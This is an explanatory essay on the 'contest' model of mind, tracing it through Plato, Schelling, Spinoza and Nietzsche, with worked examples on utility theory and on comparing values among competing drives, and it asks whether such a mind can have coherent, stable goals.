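# The mind as a contest among drives, and whether such a mind can have coherent and stable goals

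## What does it mean to model a mind as a contest?

The contest model of mind is the view that a mind's thoughts and actions result from competition among its parts, with no separate ruler above them. On this view, when someone decides to have another drink, one desire has won out over the others, without a commander inside the head picking it. Spinoza, Nietzsche, Freud and Dennett each developed a version of the idea, and the battlefield is a common image for it.

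If a mind is a contest among drives, it is harder to say what its goals are. People usually explain an action by saying what the agent wanted. If actions are the outcomes of a competition, it is not obvious that the agent as a whole wanted anything, or that it will still want on Friday what it wanted on Monday.

### Plato's argument from thirst

A patient is thirsty on the night before an operation and has instructions not to drink. She wants the water and she holds back from it, both at once. Plato, in the *Republic*, took cases of this kind as evidence that the soul has parts. (The Greek word covers the mind, and also whatever makes a body alive.)

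Plato starts from the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing and at the same time. The qualifications deal with apparent exceptions. A man who stands still while waving his hands does not break the principle, because one part of him rests and another moves. A spinning top can stand still with respect to its axis while moving with respect to its circumference. Plato then counts wanting and refusing as opposites, like drawing a thing close and pushing it away. A thirsty person who refuses to drink wants and refuses the same water at the same time, so whatever draws her to it must differ from whatever holds her back. Plato attributes the wanting to appetite and the refusal to reason, because in the cases he has in mind the refusal comes from calculation.

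Plato finds one more part, spirit, in anger and indignation. A man called Leontius, passing the place of execution outside Athens, wanted to look at the corpses but was also repelled by them. He covered his head, then gave in, ran up to the bodies and cursed his own eyes. Plato infers that anger is not part of appetite, because it can fight appetite. He holds that it is not part of reason either, because small children are full of anger long before they can reason.

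The conclusion is that the soul includes "at least two distinct subjects", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul* puts it, which leaves open how many there are. The philosopher Eric Brown points out in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic* that appetites can conflict with one another too. A man who is both hungry and sleepy wants to get up for food and wants to stay in bed. If that counts as opposition, appetite has parts of its own, and it is hard to see where the dividing should stop. Plato himself offers the principle only as a hypothesis, and says that whatever he has based on it fails if it turns out to be false.

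The argument also leaves open how the parts make up one mind. My reason and my appetite belong together in a way that my reason and your appetite do not, and Brown asks why. The *Republic* never spells out an answer, so he pieces one together from several of Plato's dialogues. On this account, parts form a whole when their arrangement lets the whole do its work, as with a ship or a living body. This kind of unity comes in degrees. The parts of one mind also affect each other causally, whereas a growth in your anger does not automatically change my hunger. Plato compares desire to a stream, in which a strong flow towards one thing weakens the flow towards others.

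The argument also requires the opposites to occur together, which limits it more in everyday cases than in Plato's. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) recalls seeing a film about an Antarctic explorer and resolving to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He describes a warm boy who made that decision at bedtime and a cold boy who woke in the night, cursed the warm one and resolved to restore the blanket the next day. But at the next bedtime the warm boy chose again, and he always made the same decision. Plato's principle allows a single undivided thing to refuse a blanket at bedtime and want it hours later. Schelling thinks that the willing spirit and the weak flesh "frequently alternate rather than coincide", and if he is right, many familiar struggles give no support to Plato's division.

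### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls the mind a contest may be making only the as-if claim, that a person's behaviour can be described as if parts were competing. The stronger real-parts claim is that distinct parts exist inside the person and really do compete. The no-ruler claim adds that there is no subject beyond their competition.

Schelling makes only the as-if claim. In his later lectures, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he says he would rather not commit himself on whether there really are two selves. His practical point is that people manage their own later behaviour much as they would manage somebody else's. They put the alarm clock across the room, or tie mittens on their own hands to stop themselves scratching in their sleep, as they would for a child. These methods work whether or not there are two selves.

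Suppose the boy's mother watches what he does with his blanket for a week. She may find it useful to think of him as two boys, because she can then predict that the cold one's promises will not bind the warm one, and leave a spare blanket within reach of the bed. But she believes there is really one boy, who cannot remember at bedtime what being cold is like. She accepts the as-if claim. She denies the real-parts claim because, on her account, nothing inside him competes, and his judgement changes as a memory fades. She also denies the no-ruler claim, because a single subject, her son, makes each of these decisions, though he makes them badly. Descartes would probably have agreed with her. Brown quotes him as finding no parts in himself when he considers himself as a thinking thing.

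Behaviour alone may not settle who is right. Schelling says that in ordinary life it is as if a timeless "superself" refereed evenhandedly among a person's changing wants, but that this referee is missing in the cases that interest him. He notes that two other writers on self-control, Gordon Winston and Howard Margolis, do find a referee, and he is not sure whether they see something different or only use a different method.

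One can also accept that the mind has real parts and still reject the claim that none of them rules. Plato did, because he thought reason ought to rule the other parts and does so in a good soul. Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, turns this into an objection to contest views generally. In the "Combat Model", which she finds in Hume, reason and passion are separate sources of motivation that struggle for control. In the "Constitutional Model", which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs within one system. She thinks an action has to come from the person as a whole, so if one force in me simply overpowers the rest, something has happened inside me, but it is unclear that I have done anything.

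Another of Korsgaard's essays, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, offers a defender of the contest model part of a reply. Korsgaard grants that a person may be a bundle of parts and experiences, but argues that the person is still one agent on practical grounds, because however many things you want to do, you in fact do one rather than another. On this view, a person can be a single agent without any one part being in command. But knowing that a person settles each conflict gives us little reason to think that today's choice will fit with yesterday's.

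Some of the disagreement may also come from different meanings of "self". In *You are both one self and many selves*, Roelofs distinguishes between a persona, such as a personality or a set of values, which emerges from mental processes, and the substrate that makes those processes possible. A person might have several conflicting personas within one substrate. The no-ruler claim is easier to believe about personas, since hardly anyone who denies a ruling self means to deny that there is one brain.

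### Drives and sub-agents

Theories also differ over how much mental capacity they give each part. A drive is a standing tendency towards one kind of end, such as eating or resting, and it need not have beliefs or plans. Plato describes thirst this way. He says that thirst as such is for drink, not for hot or cold drink, much or little drink, or even good drink. He insists on this last point because somebody might object that everyone desires good things. If thirst included a judgement about what is good, it would be much harder to distinguish from the reasoning that opposes it.

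A sub-agent is a part of a mind that a theory treats as having its own preferences, and sometimes its own beliefs. Schelling's smoker grinds his cigarettes down the disposal, swears never to smoke again, and three hours later is out looking for a shop that is still open. A bare drive, like thirst as Plato describes it, could not do this by itself, because looking for an open shop takes some idea of where shops are and when they close. Either the part that craves tobacco has beliefs and can plan, or it is a bare drive that has taken control of the person's general ability to plan.

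Scholars of Plato argue over the same choice. Christopher Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues that appetite is not cognitively primitive and can reason about means and form a conception of its own good. Plato calls appetite the money-loving part because money buys food, drink and sex, which looks like reasoning about means. Brown instead holds that when appetite grows powerful enough, reason begins to calculate on its behalf. For example, a young man who has seen his honour-loving father reduced to poverty works out that money is the safer thing to pursue.

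Each option has a drawback. A sub-agent with beliefs and preferences is itself a small mind, so the same questions arise about it, including whether it is also a contest. Drives avoid this regress, but a drive only pulls more or less hard. It doesn't rank ski trips against weeks at the sea, and we need to be able to talk about rankings to ask whether a whole mind has coherent goals.

### Preferences and utility functions

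Suppose Mara is choosing a holiday. She prefers a ski trip to a week at the sea, and the sea to staying at home. She also has preferences among gambles, such as a ski trip that will turn into a week at home if the snow fails. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out four conditions that preferences like hers must meet if one is to sum them up in a single set of numbers.

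- Completeness: for any two options, Mara either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes skiing at least as much as the sea, and the sea at least as much as home, then she likes skiing at least as much as home.
- Continuity: good enough odds can make up for a bad possible outcome. Some gamble between skiing and home, with skiing likely enough, beats the sea for certain, and some gamble with home likely enough loses to it.
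- Independence: since she prefers skiing to the sea, she also prefers a coin toss between skiing and home to a coin toss between the sea and home. Home is the same half of both tosses and should make no difference.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if some utility function fits its preferences. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. If a gamble gives the agent a chance *p* of skiing and otherwise leaves it at home, that average is *p* × u(skiing) + (1 − *p*) × u(home).

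To find Mara's numbers, we can give skiing 10 and home 0, then ask her what chance of skiing would make a gamble between the two exactly as good as the sea for certain. If she says 60%, the sea gets 6. A 70% chance of skiing is then worth 7, which is more than the sea, and a coin toss is worth 5, which is less. Economists call an agent whose choices fit such numbers an expected-utility maximiser, and preferences that fit one utility function are coherent. The utility function is itself an as-if description, so Mara doesn't need to have numbers in her head.

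Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If Mara is indifferent between two holidays, adding a free dinner to one will make her prefer it, but if she has a gap in her preferences, she may still prefer neither. A mind with several parts could easily have such gaps, since one part may rank a holiday by the sea above one at home while another ranks them the other way. Philosophers dispute whether a clever trader could exploit an agent with these gaps.

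### Comparability and value stability

Mara's numbers have no natural unit. Doubling them all, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change any of her choices. This isn't a problem while she is a single chooser. Now suppose she has two sub-agents, one adventurous and one tired, and her decision rule (whatever turns their competing demands into one action) is to add up their scores.

| | Skiing | Sea | Home |
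|---|---|---|---|
| Adventurous part | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Tired part | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Sum | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Tired part, with its numbers tripled | 0 | 15 | 24 |
| New sum | 10 | 21 | 24 |

The sea wins on the original numbers and home wins after the tripling, although neither part's preferences have changed. Adding scores makes sense only if there is some fact about how large one part's gain is compared with another part's loss. The two are comparable if they can be measured on a common scale. A vote among the parts wouldn't require comparability, since it uses only their rankings.

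In ordinary cases, Schelling assumes that competing values can be compared, and that a sensible adult divides time among moods as a parent divides benefits among children. In hard cases, he calls the values "incompatible or uncompromisable". He also notes that whoever makes the comparison may be a party to the dispute. In his own example, "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented" because he writes about getting up in the morning only when he is awake.

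Value stability is the persistence of an agent's goals through learning, experience and changes in the strength of its parts. An agent with stable values can still want different things at different times, as people like different foods at breakfast and at dinner. Schelling describes a man who is a warrior by day and a romantic by night, and whose values are stable because in neither mood he wants to thwart the other. Schelling's test is what a person does now about a want he expects to have later. A traveller who knows he will want to watch the late film normally makes sure his hotel room has a television. When Schelling is in conflict with himself, he asks for a room without one, and would pay extra to have the set disconnected.

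Stability can also differ between the parts of a mind and the whole. The self that wants to smoke and the self that wants healthy lungs may each keep the same goal for thirty years, while the person they make up quits every January and relapses every February. Judging the whole mind by what it does, we can ask whether it has coherent goals, so that one utility function could describe its choices, and whether those goals last. A mind could be coherent every day but want something new each week, or it could repeat the same contradiction for a lifetime.

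## How does Spinoza explain the mind as a struggle among ideas?

In the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza's version of the contest model, the competing parts are ideas. In *The Ethics* (1677), he treats a human mind as one complex idea that contains many simpler ones, and explains belief, doubt and decision by the effects these ideas have on each other. Nietzsche later gave drives a similar role. Spinoza set the book out like a geometry textbook, in five parts with numbered propositions. Scholars cite it by part and proposition, so II P49 is Proposition 49 of Part II.

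### Belief without a separate will

Descartes divided judgement between two faculties. The intellect supplies an idea, such as a horse with wings, and the will affirms it, denies it or suspends judgement. On this account, a person can think about a winged horse without believing in it, and if she believes something false, she has misused her will.

Spinoza replies in II P48 and P49 that no such faculty exists. There are only particular acts of affirming and denying, and "the will" is a general word for them, as "stone-ness" is for stones. Each idea already includes its own affirmation. In his example, a child whose only idea is of a winged horse will take the horse to be there, because to think of a winged horse is already to affirm wings of a horse. (Justin Steinberg notes in *Two Puzzles Concerning Spinoza’s Conception of Belief* that the original example was probably just a boy imagining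 a horse, and that later editors and translators added the wings.) An adult can think of the same horse without believing in it only because she has other ideas that exclude it, such as an idea of what horses are really like.

So we believe an idea unless something interferes, and disbelief, rather than belief, needs explaining. Spinoza makes a similar point about the sun, which looks about two hundred feet away. It still looks that near after we learn the true distance, but we are no longer mistaken, because we now have a stronger idea that excludes the first.

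His official proof is weak. He argues that nobody can think of a triangle without affirming that its angles equal two right angles, or affirm this without thinking of a triangle, and generalises from that example to all ideas. Lin points out in *Affirmation, Judgment, and Epistemic Theodicy in Descartes and Spinoza* that the generalisation fails: I affirm that Paris is the capital of France, but someone else could have the idea of Paris without affirming that. At most, every idea involves some affirmation, and a follower of Descartes could accept this and leave the remaining affirmations to the will. Spinoza has better support in II P48, where he argues that every act of the mind has a cause, which has a cause in turn. If that is right, even a separate faculty of assent would respond to whatever acted on it most strongly, so it could not judge the contest from outside.

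### Striving and affects

In III P6 Spinoza states that each thing, as far as it can by its own power, strives to persevere in its being, and in III P7 he identifies this striving (*conatus* in Latin) with the thing's actual essence. Striving requires no wish or plan, and Spinoza attributes it to everything in nature. Since he counts ideas as things, an idea also tends to go on existing and having effects until something stops it.

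For Spinoza, an affect, roughly an emotion, is a change in the body's power of acting, together with the idea of that change. Joy is a passage to greater power and sadness a passage to less. Desire is a person's striving when she is conscious of it. In the note to III P9, Spinoza says that we judge things good because we want them, rather than wanting them because we judge them good. On this view, a person has no independent ranking of goals that could correct her desires, because her rankings come from those desires.

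### A merchant waits for his ship

Suppose an Amsterdam merchant's ship is three weeks overdue. Its cargo will fetch 10,000 guilders if the ship arrives. A speculator offers to pay him 5,000 for the cargo tonight, whether or not the ship comes in.

When the merchant pictures the ship entering the harbour, he affirms that it is coming home and feels joy. When he pictures it on the sea bed, he affirms that it has sunk and feels sadness. Either idea by itself would convince him, but he has both, so he doubts. Spinoza defines hope as an unsteady joy, and fear as an unsteady sadness, at the idea of something whose outcome we doubt. He concludes that nobody hopes without also fearing, since a man who hopes his ship will arrive must be imagining something that could prevent it.

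The merchant picks up the pen to sign and puts it down again. Spinoza's term for the merchant's condition, in the note to III P17, is translated as "wavering" or "vacillation" of mind. It arises from two contrary affects, and Spinoza says it is to the affects what doubt is to the imagination.

He can't just decide to stop being afraid. According to IV P7, only a contrary and stronger affect can restrain an affect. A friend then shows him the port's records, in which nineteen out of twenty ships this late came home. That makes the cargo worth 9,500 guilders on average, so he should refuse the offer unless losing the cargo would ruin him. The merchant understands the calculation and finds no error in it. But according to IV P14, true knowledge of good and evil can restrain an affect only insofar as it is itself an affect, not merely because it is true. If the calculation reassures him, his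 fear will shrink, but otherwise he may well accept the offer.

Part V opens with the axiom that when two contrary actions arise in one subject, one or both must change until they are no longer contrary. If a pilot boat brings news that removes the merchant's doubt, his hope turns into confidence or his fear into despair. Without news, one of the affects may grow until it determines what he does. The axiom resembles Plato's principle about opposites, but Plato used his to show that the soul has parts, whereas Spinoza takes the parts for granted and concludes that something in the mind must change.

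This gives the mind only limited coherence. The axiom does not determine which affect gives way or how soon, so the merchant's conflict tonight may end differently from the one over his last ship. New conflicts also keep arising, because human beings are parts of nature and, according to IV P4, always subject to passions, which are affects produced partly by external causes.

### What makes one idea prevail?

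Michael Della Rocca's *The Power of an Idea* (2003) is an influential attempt to explain why Spinoza thinks every idea is an affirmation. Colbourne (2022) reconstructs the argument in *The Joy and Sorrow of Believing*. Spinoza equates affirming with willing, and willing with acting. An idea acts if it contributes at all to an effect, and every idea does, because each influences what a person strives to do. In Della Rocca's example, a thirsty person has a glass of what looks like water, but a reliable source has told her it contains turpentine. She doesn't drink it, but the idea of water still has some force, because she would have drunk if she didn't also have the idea of turpentine. On this view, the defeated idea is also a belief, or something very like one.

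Diane Steinberg proposes instead the dominance model, on which a person believes something only if their idea of it is stronger than every idea they have that excludes it. Colbourne prefers this model because otherwise someone who is sure that the earth is round would, while watching a documentary about flat-earthers, count as briefly believing that it is both round and flat. Della Rocca regards the disagreement as terminological, and he is largely right as far as the outcome of the contest is concerned. Both sides agree that ideas differ in force, and both need to explain where that force comes from.

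One answer is that each idea has its own force. Diane Steinberg derives this from the doctrine of striving, which holds that every finite thing, including an idea, has some power to continue in existence. Colbourne accepts this but thinks it leaves out why one idea should have more power than another, which he argues depends on the idea's connections. A board that would break under a man's weight may hold when someone screws it to several others. An idea with many links to other ideas is likewise harder to dislodge, because removing it means breaking the links or changing the ideas at the other end. The links may be logical, like those between triangles and angles, or they may come from experience. In Spinoza's example, the sight of a horse makes a farmer think of ploughing and a soldier think of war. Colbourne adds that the mind's overall striving supports ideas that bring joy and resists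 those that bring sadness. He admits that he is extending Spinoza, although Spinoza does say in V P13 that an image flourishes more often the more images are joined to it.

The merchant's case shows why this answer is attractive. His fear may be connected to his brother's shipwreck, the gossip at the exchange and a loan that falls due in March, while his friend's sum is connected to almost nothing else he thinks about. Links also make "the strongest idea wins" less empty, because we can examine them before we know which idea will win. If we could identify the strongest idea only by waiting to see which one won, the rule would explain nothing.

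But a poorly connected idea can still win. Justin Steinberg describes a committed vegetarian who very occasionally gives in to bacon. She never buys it or daydreams about it, and her craving has few links to the rest of her life. Her vegetarianism survives these lapses because it connects with so much else. Connections therefore seem to better explain which ideas last than which idea wins at a particular moment. The smell of bacon cooking may explain the lapse, since in IV P5 Spinoza measures the force of a passion by the power of its external cause compared with our own.

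Steinberg also distinguishes the strength of a belief from the strength of an affect, a difference that the glass example blurs. A person may be fairly confident that the glass holds water but still refuse to drink it, because the thought of swallowing turpentine repels her more than the thought of water attracts her. In the same way, the merchant could believe that his ship is safe and sell the cargo anyway. Colbourne objects that this distinction splits a power that Spinoza treats as single, and suggests that behaviour depends on the whole arrangement of a person's ideas rather than on the dominant one.

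That suggestion changes the decision rule. If the strongest single affect wins, the merchant's one great hope beats any number of smaller fears, but if all the forces combine, three modest fears may outweigh it. Lin also favours combination, describing action as the result of a net force. IV P7 fits either reading, since Spinoza does not say there whether several weak affects can combine into a strong one. Under either rule, he can explain how affects are comparable, because every joy or sadness is a change in the same thing, a person's power of acting. However, he gives no unit for measuring that power.

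Lin's deeper objection is that belief should not be explained by force. I can believe that my coffee cup exists without having any tendency to protect it. He proposes that every idea presents the world as being a certain way, and strives for whatever would help to preserve us if the world were that way. Justin Steinberg (2023), in *The Affirmative Mind*, defends a closer connection between striving and belief, arguing that for a mind to strive just is for it to affirm the existence of the objects of its ideas. Both accounts still treat the mind as a struggle, because on each of them the relative power of conflicting ideas determines what happens.

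### Is reason one more contestant?

Spinoza rejects the claim, which he attributes to Descartes and the Stoics, that the will can gain absolute command over the passions. According to IV P14, a true judgement can restrain an affect only by being an affect itself, not by being true. He quotes Ovid's Medea, who sees and approves the better course but follows the worse.

Medea, who sees the better course but follows the worse, is hard for Spinoza to explain. In IV P8 he calls knowledge of good and evil "nothing but an affect of joy or sadness", so far as we are conscious of it. On Steinberg's reading, judging one course better than another is just being more strongly drawn to it, so anyone who follows the worse course must judge it better at that moment. Steinberg offers a solution he admits is somewhat speculative, which is to distinguish the judgement that prevails at the moment of decision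 from the one a person holds most steadily over time. If the merchant has thought all week that he should keep his cargo, but signs it away in one bad hour, he acts against his steadier judgement, although not against the one that was strongest when he signed.

Reason has advantages over other ideas in this struggle. Adequate ideas, Spinoza's term for ideas that give a complete understanding of their objects, do not conflict with one another. They also correct for time. Spinoza argues in IV P66 that an adequate idea of a future thing would affect us as strongly as one of a present thing. Colbourne gives the example of a drinker on a Saturday night, who can weigh tomorrow's hangover properly only if the thought of it affects him now.

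Reason can also change the links among other ideas. In the note to V P10, Spinoza advises people to think often, while calm, about the wrongs that others commonly do and how best to meet them with generosity. This maxim becomes linked to the image of an insult, so it comes to mind when someone insults them. Rehearsing the maxim uses the ordinary laws of association, and the maxim still has to be stronger than the person's anger when the insult comes. Reason here is a set of ideas that agree with each other and that a person can strengthen by practice, without the kind of authority Plato gave it.

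Lin (2010), in *The Power of Reason in Spinoza*, stresses that for Spinoza being rational takes more than having coherent preferences or maximising expected utility. It also requires loving the right objects, so a miser whose choices all fit one utility function would not count as fully rational.

### A stable form or a stable goal?

If ideas keep displacing each other, something must make them parts of the same mind. Spinoza draws his answer from physics, in a short treatise on bodies after II P13. He explains that several bodies form one individual when they pass their motions to each other in a fixed ratio. The individual remains the same if it moves, grows in proportion, or replaces old parts with new ones that serve the same function, as a human body does when it eats. Since Spinoza holds that the mind is the idea of the body, Lin applies this account to both, and treats the mind as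 a complex idea whose parts belong together because of how they function.

The ratio can also change too much. In the note to IV P39, Spinoza mentions a Spanish poet who recovered from an illness but remembered so little of his past that he did not believe he had written his own plays. Spinoza doubts that the poet was still the same man, although his body had never become a corpse.

The fixed ratio gives a mind a stable form, but whether it also gives the mind a stable goal depends on how specific a goal must be. The merchant strives to persevere in his being at both twenty and sixty, but this striving leads him to buy ships when he is young and to want nothing to do with them when he is old. Spinoza expects such changes, and says in III P51 that the same object can affect the same person differently at different times. "Persevere" is too general to rank the merchant's options tonight, because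 keeping the cargo and selling it can both look like ways of looking after himself.

Even this general goal may consist of two goals. In *Perseverance, Power, and Eternity*, Della Rocca takes Spinoza to hold that each thing strives both to persist and to increase its power of acting. A review of his work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the apparent conflict between these goals with the example of a farmer who risks injury by working long hours.

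The striving of a part also does not always serve the whole. In Lin's example, the heart helps to maintain the body by maintaining its own organisation, and many ideas contribute to a mind in the same way. But he argues that an idea which is a passion can have interests that diverge from those of the mind it belongs to. It cannot destroy that mind, but its effects may keep the mind going at less than its full power. The merchant's fear could make him sell cargo after cargo at half price for years, and he would remain the same individual throughout.

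## How does Nietzsche make the self an order among drives?

Spinoza wrote that he had tried to understand human actions rather than laugh at them, lament them or curse them. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) disagrees with this remark in section 333 of *The Gay Science*, which Thomas Common translated in 1910 as *The Joyful Wisdom*. In his view, understanding results from the urges to laugh, lament and curse rather than standing above them. Each urge first produces its own one-sided view, then these views conflict, and sometimes they reach a settlement that concedes something to each. We are conscious only of the settlement, so we mistake it for something calm and impartial.

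Nietzsche describes a contest among drives rather than among ideas, as Spinoza did. He never set out a theory of drives in one place, but discussed them in short numbered sections across several books. These remarks generally suggest that a self is an order among drives, and that who someone is depends on which of her drives command and which obey.

### What is a drive?

Writers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries used "drive" and "instinct" for whatever makes an animal serve a purpose it does not know about. Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche’s Philosophical Psychology*, gives one of their examples, a solitary wasp that stores grubs beside her eggs. The grubs will feed her larvae, but she has never seen a larva and will be dead before hers hatch. Schopenhauer, a great influence on Nietzsche, thought that people fall in love similarly. The lover believes that a particular woman will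 make him happy, but his drive serves reproduction by making her seem more alluring than anyone else.

Katsafanas argues that Nietzsche's drives also work by changing how things look. He defines a drive as a disposition that gives a person an evaluative orientation, so that some things stand out to her as tempting, insulting or pitiful. In section 119 of *Daybreak* (1881), Nietzsche imagines that someone laughs at us as we cross a marketplace. One person shakes it off, another picks a quarrel, a third checks his clothes and a fourth starts to wonder what laughter is. Each person's response depends on which drive happens to be at its height at that moment.

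A drive of this kind is more than the simple pull that Plato found in thirst, because it also shapes how a person sees the situation. It can operate even without a suitable occasion, so an aggressive man with no enemy at hand will find an insult in a cashier's inattention. Katsafanas borrows from Freud a distinction between a drive's aim, such as aggression, which stays the same, and its object, which can be almost anything and may change from hour to hour.

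### How chance feeds the drives

Suppose Ruth is a barrister with two strong drives that Nietzsche mentions in section 119, combativeness and benevolence. When a frightened witness hesitates, she wants both to tear his story apart and to put him at ease.

Nietzsche compares a person to a polyp, a many-armed sea creature, and says that daily events throw food to one arm or another at random. A drive that finds nothing it can use withers after some days or months, like a plant without rain, while other drives get more than they need. Nobody plans which drives are fed, because people can hardly name their own drives, let alone say what nourishes them. If Ruth's first job was with a ferocious trial lawyer, her combativeness may have been well fed for twenty years, whereas a job in family mediation might have made her gentler.

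So the strength of a drive depends partly on luck, and the fully grown person is as accidental as the feeding of their drives. The passage also gives reason to doubt that anyone starts life with a settled ranking of goals. However, Nietzsche offers no evidence beyond his own observation, and he himself calls the claim that dreams partly make up for the missing food a supposition.

### Six ways of fighting a drive

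Section 109 of *Daybreak* lists six methods for reducing the violence of a drive. If Ruth comes to hate what her combativeness does to her family, she could try any of them.

1. She can avoid opportunities. She gives up trials and stops reading her rivals' articles, and the drive slowly shrinks for lack of food while her other drives stay as they were.
2. She can put the drive on a timetable, with boxing on Tuesdays and Fridays and no quarrels in between. The drive may be as strong as before, but it now leaves her in peace between sessions, and Nietzsche thinks that she may then be able to move on to the first method.
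3. She can overfeed it, by quarrelling with everyone until she is sick of quarrels. The disgust then works against the drive. But she has to feed the drive before the disgust arrives, and Nietzsche says that people who try this usually end like the rider who rode his horse to death and broke his own neck.
4. She can attach a painful thought to it. If she pictures her daughter's face whenever she is about to shout, the picture will eventually come without effort. The drive keeps its strength but meets an opposing force, such as love or shame, each time it stirs. Nietzsche mentions people who have held off suicide by imagining the grief of their families. Pride can do the same work, as it did for Byron, who refused to be "the slave of any appetite".
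5. She can redirect her energy, by taking on exhausting work or by indulging another drive. She might even indulge all her other drives at once, so that they eat the food the tyrant wanted for itself. This assumes that drives draw on a limited common supply, much as Plato assumed when he compared desire to a stream.
6. She can weaken her whole body, as an ascetic does by fasting. Her combativeness will then have less force, but if all her drives weaken in proportion, the balance among them stays where it was. Nietzsche adds that the ascetic ruins his vigour and often his reason as well.

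The fourth method is close to Spinoza's advice about rehearsing maxims. But Nietzsche denies that Ruth controls whether she wants to fight the drive, which method she picks or whether it succeeds. When she complains about her temper, he says, "it is one drive which is complaining about another", and her intellect is only the blind instrument of the drive opposing her temper. Section 117 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) likewise describes the will to overcome an affect as only the will of another affect, or of several others.

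The argument is that a violent drive would not trouble us unless something else in us opposed it. This is plausible, but it shows only that resistance needs a motive, not that the intellect contributes nothing of its own. Ruth cannot starve her combativeness until she works out what feeds it, and if she gets this wrong, the drive will survive. Nietzsche ends the section by saying that our intellect will have to take sides in the struggle, which is odd if the intellect is a blind instrument.

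### Why compare the soul to a society?

In section 12 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche attacks the belief that the soul is indivisible and indestructible, like an atom. He keeps the word "soul" but suggests that the soul might be mortal, or might be a social structure made up of drives and affects. A society has a character and a history even though it has no indivisible core, and it can admit new members, change its government or fall apart.

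In section 19, Nietzsche uses the comparison to explain why a mind with many parts feels like one thing. When Ruth decides to stop shouting, her decision seems to her a single act of will. Nietzsche finds several things in that act, including bodily sensations, a commanding thought, and the pleasure of commanding. One part of her commands and another obeys, but because she calls both of them "I", she overlooks the division and supposes that her willing alone was enough to produce the silence. Nietzsche likens this to a ruling class that identifies itself with the successes of the commonwealth.

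In section 6, Nietzsche writes that every drive "wants to be master" and would like to present itself as the ultimate purpose of existence. He reads the great philosophical systems as unintended memoirs, in which a philosopher's morality reveals the order of rank among his innermost drives. By contrast, he thinks an ordinary scholar's drive to knowledge may run like a small wound-up clock, while the scholar's real interests lie in his family, money or politics. The drive to knowledge may then keep him busy all day without ruling him, because a drive rules a person when the others work towards its ends.

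The comparison with a society leaves open what kind of government the soul has. Section 19 suggests an aristocracy, in which the preferences of a few count as the will of all. The settlement in *The Gay Science* is more like a treaty, in which each party keeps some of its rights. These decision rules would often give different results. If Ruth's combativeness governs alone, she destroys the witness, but under a treaty she might question him hard for ten minutes and then ask the judge for a break. Miyasaki, in *Nietzsche's unwitting case for equality*, contrasts the manifold soul with Plato's picture and takes the manifold soul to support a society that cultivates harmony and freedom.

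### What would unite a person with two opposed drives?

In *Nietzschean Wholeness*, Zamosc lists ten commentators who think wholeness, for Nietzsche, is some form of inner unity, and he argues against their approach. The commentators also disagree with one another about what the unity consists in. Ruth is a useful test of their accounts because neither of her drives is weak enough to ignore.

Ken Gemes holds that a person becomes unified when a master drive directs the others toward its own ends. Suppose combativeness is Ruth's master drive. For her to be unified, her benevolence must help her fight, because a drive she merely suppresses is still at odds with the rest of her. Her benevolence might lead her to take on clients who need defending, or help her notice fear in a witness. This reading fits someone with a vocation well. But if Ruth's two drives are equally strong and neither can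 use the other, it implies that she is not yet unified, however sensibly she behaves. A master drive may also be replaced. If ten years of mediation work made benevolence her master drive, she would be unified both before and after the change, but with different goals.

In Katsafanas's work on agency, an agent is unified in acting if she approves of what she does and would go on approving if she knew more about the motives that produced it. No drive has to rule the others, so an agent with two equally strong drives can still be unified. Suppose Ruth breaks the witness and is pleased with herself, then learns that he hesitated because he has a stammer, and that her appetite for a fight had made the hesitation look like lying. She was divided when she acted if knowing how her drive had affected what she saw would have made her withdraw her approval, and unified if she would have stood by the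 cross-examination anyway.

In Nietzsche's view, Ruth can seldom run this test because people know very little about their drives. Her approval might also come from the drive whose influence she is trying to judge. And because the test applies to one action at a time, she could pass it on Monday when she is merciless and again on Tuesday when she is kind. She would be wholehearted each day, but her choices over the week might still not fit any single set of goals.

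Maudemarie Clark and David Dudrick hold that the order among drives is one of authority as well as strength. They rely on the language of command and obedience in section 19. Suppose that Ruth, who has resolved to be gentler, loses her temper with a witness and apologises. On this view, combativeness was the stronger drive for that minute, but benevolence still had the authority to speak for her, so the outburst was a lapse rather than a change of mind. An account that mentions only strength at the moment of action will struggle to distinguish the two, because the stronger drive wins in both cases.

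This account requires one drive to somehow recognise another's right to command. Clark and Dudrick accept that drives "exhibit agency of a sort", as Katsafanas reports, and they call them "proto-persons". Katsafanas objects that appealing to smaller agents inside a person explains little about how she can be an agent, a regress that also matters for Freud and Dennett. Brian Leiter's reading of Nietzsche, on which conscious willing has no effects, is a separate challenge to the evidence for authority. Stern (2015), in *Against Nietzsche's ‘Theory’ of the Drives*, recounts Leiter's comparison with someone who thinks he is playing a computer game but is watching a recording that happens to match the buttons he presses. If Leiter is right, we can learn little about what produces an action from the experience of commanding oneself described in section 19.

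We may still be able to distinguish a lapse from a change of mind without claiming that some drives have authority over others. If we borrow Justin Steinberg's solution for lapses in Spinoza, a drive's rank could be its influence over a period of years. Ruth's outburst would then be a lapse because benevolence usually wins, and because she soon apologises and takes steps to prevent another. This account doesn't require drives to be little persons, but it gives up what Clark and Dudrick wanted most, a sense in which the ruling drive has a right to rule.

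### Does Nietzsche have a theory of drives?

Stern thinks all these readings are mistaken because Nietzsche has no consistent account of the drives. He grants that Nietzsche claims, roughly, that our drives fight over what we do and that our conscious deliberations misrepresent the fight. Beyond this, he argues, Nietzsche gives incompatible answers about what drives are, how much we can know about them and how they affect deliberation.

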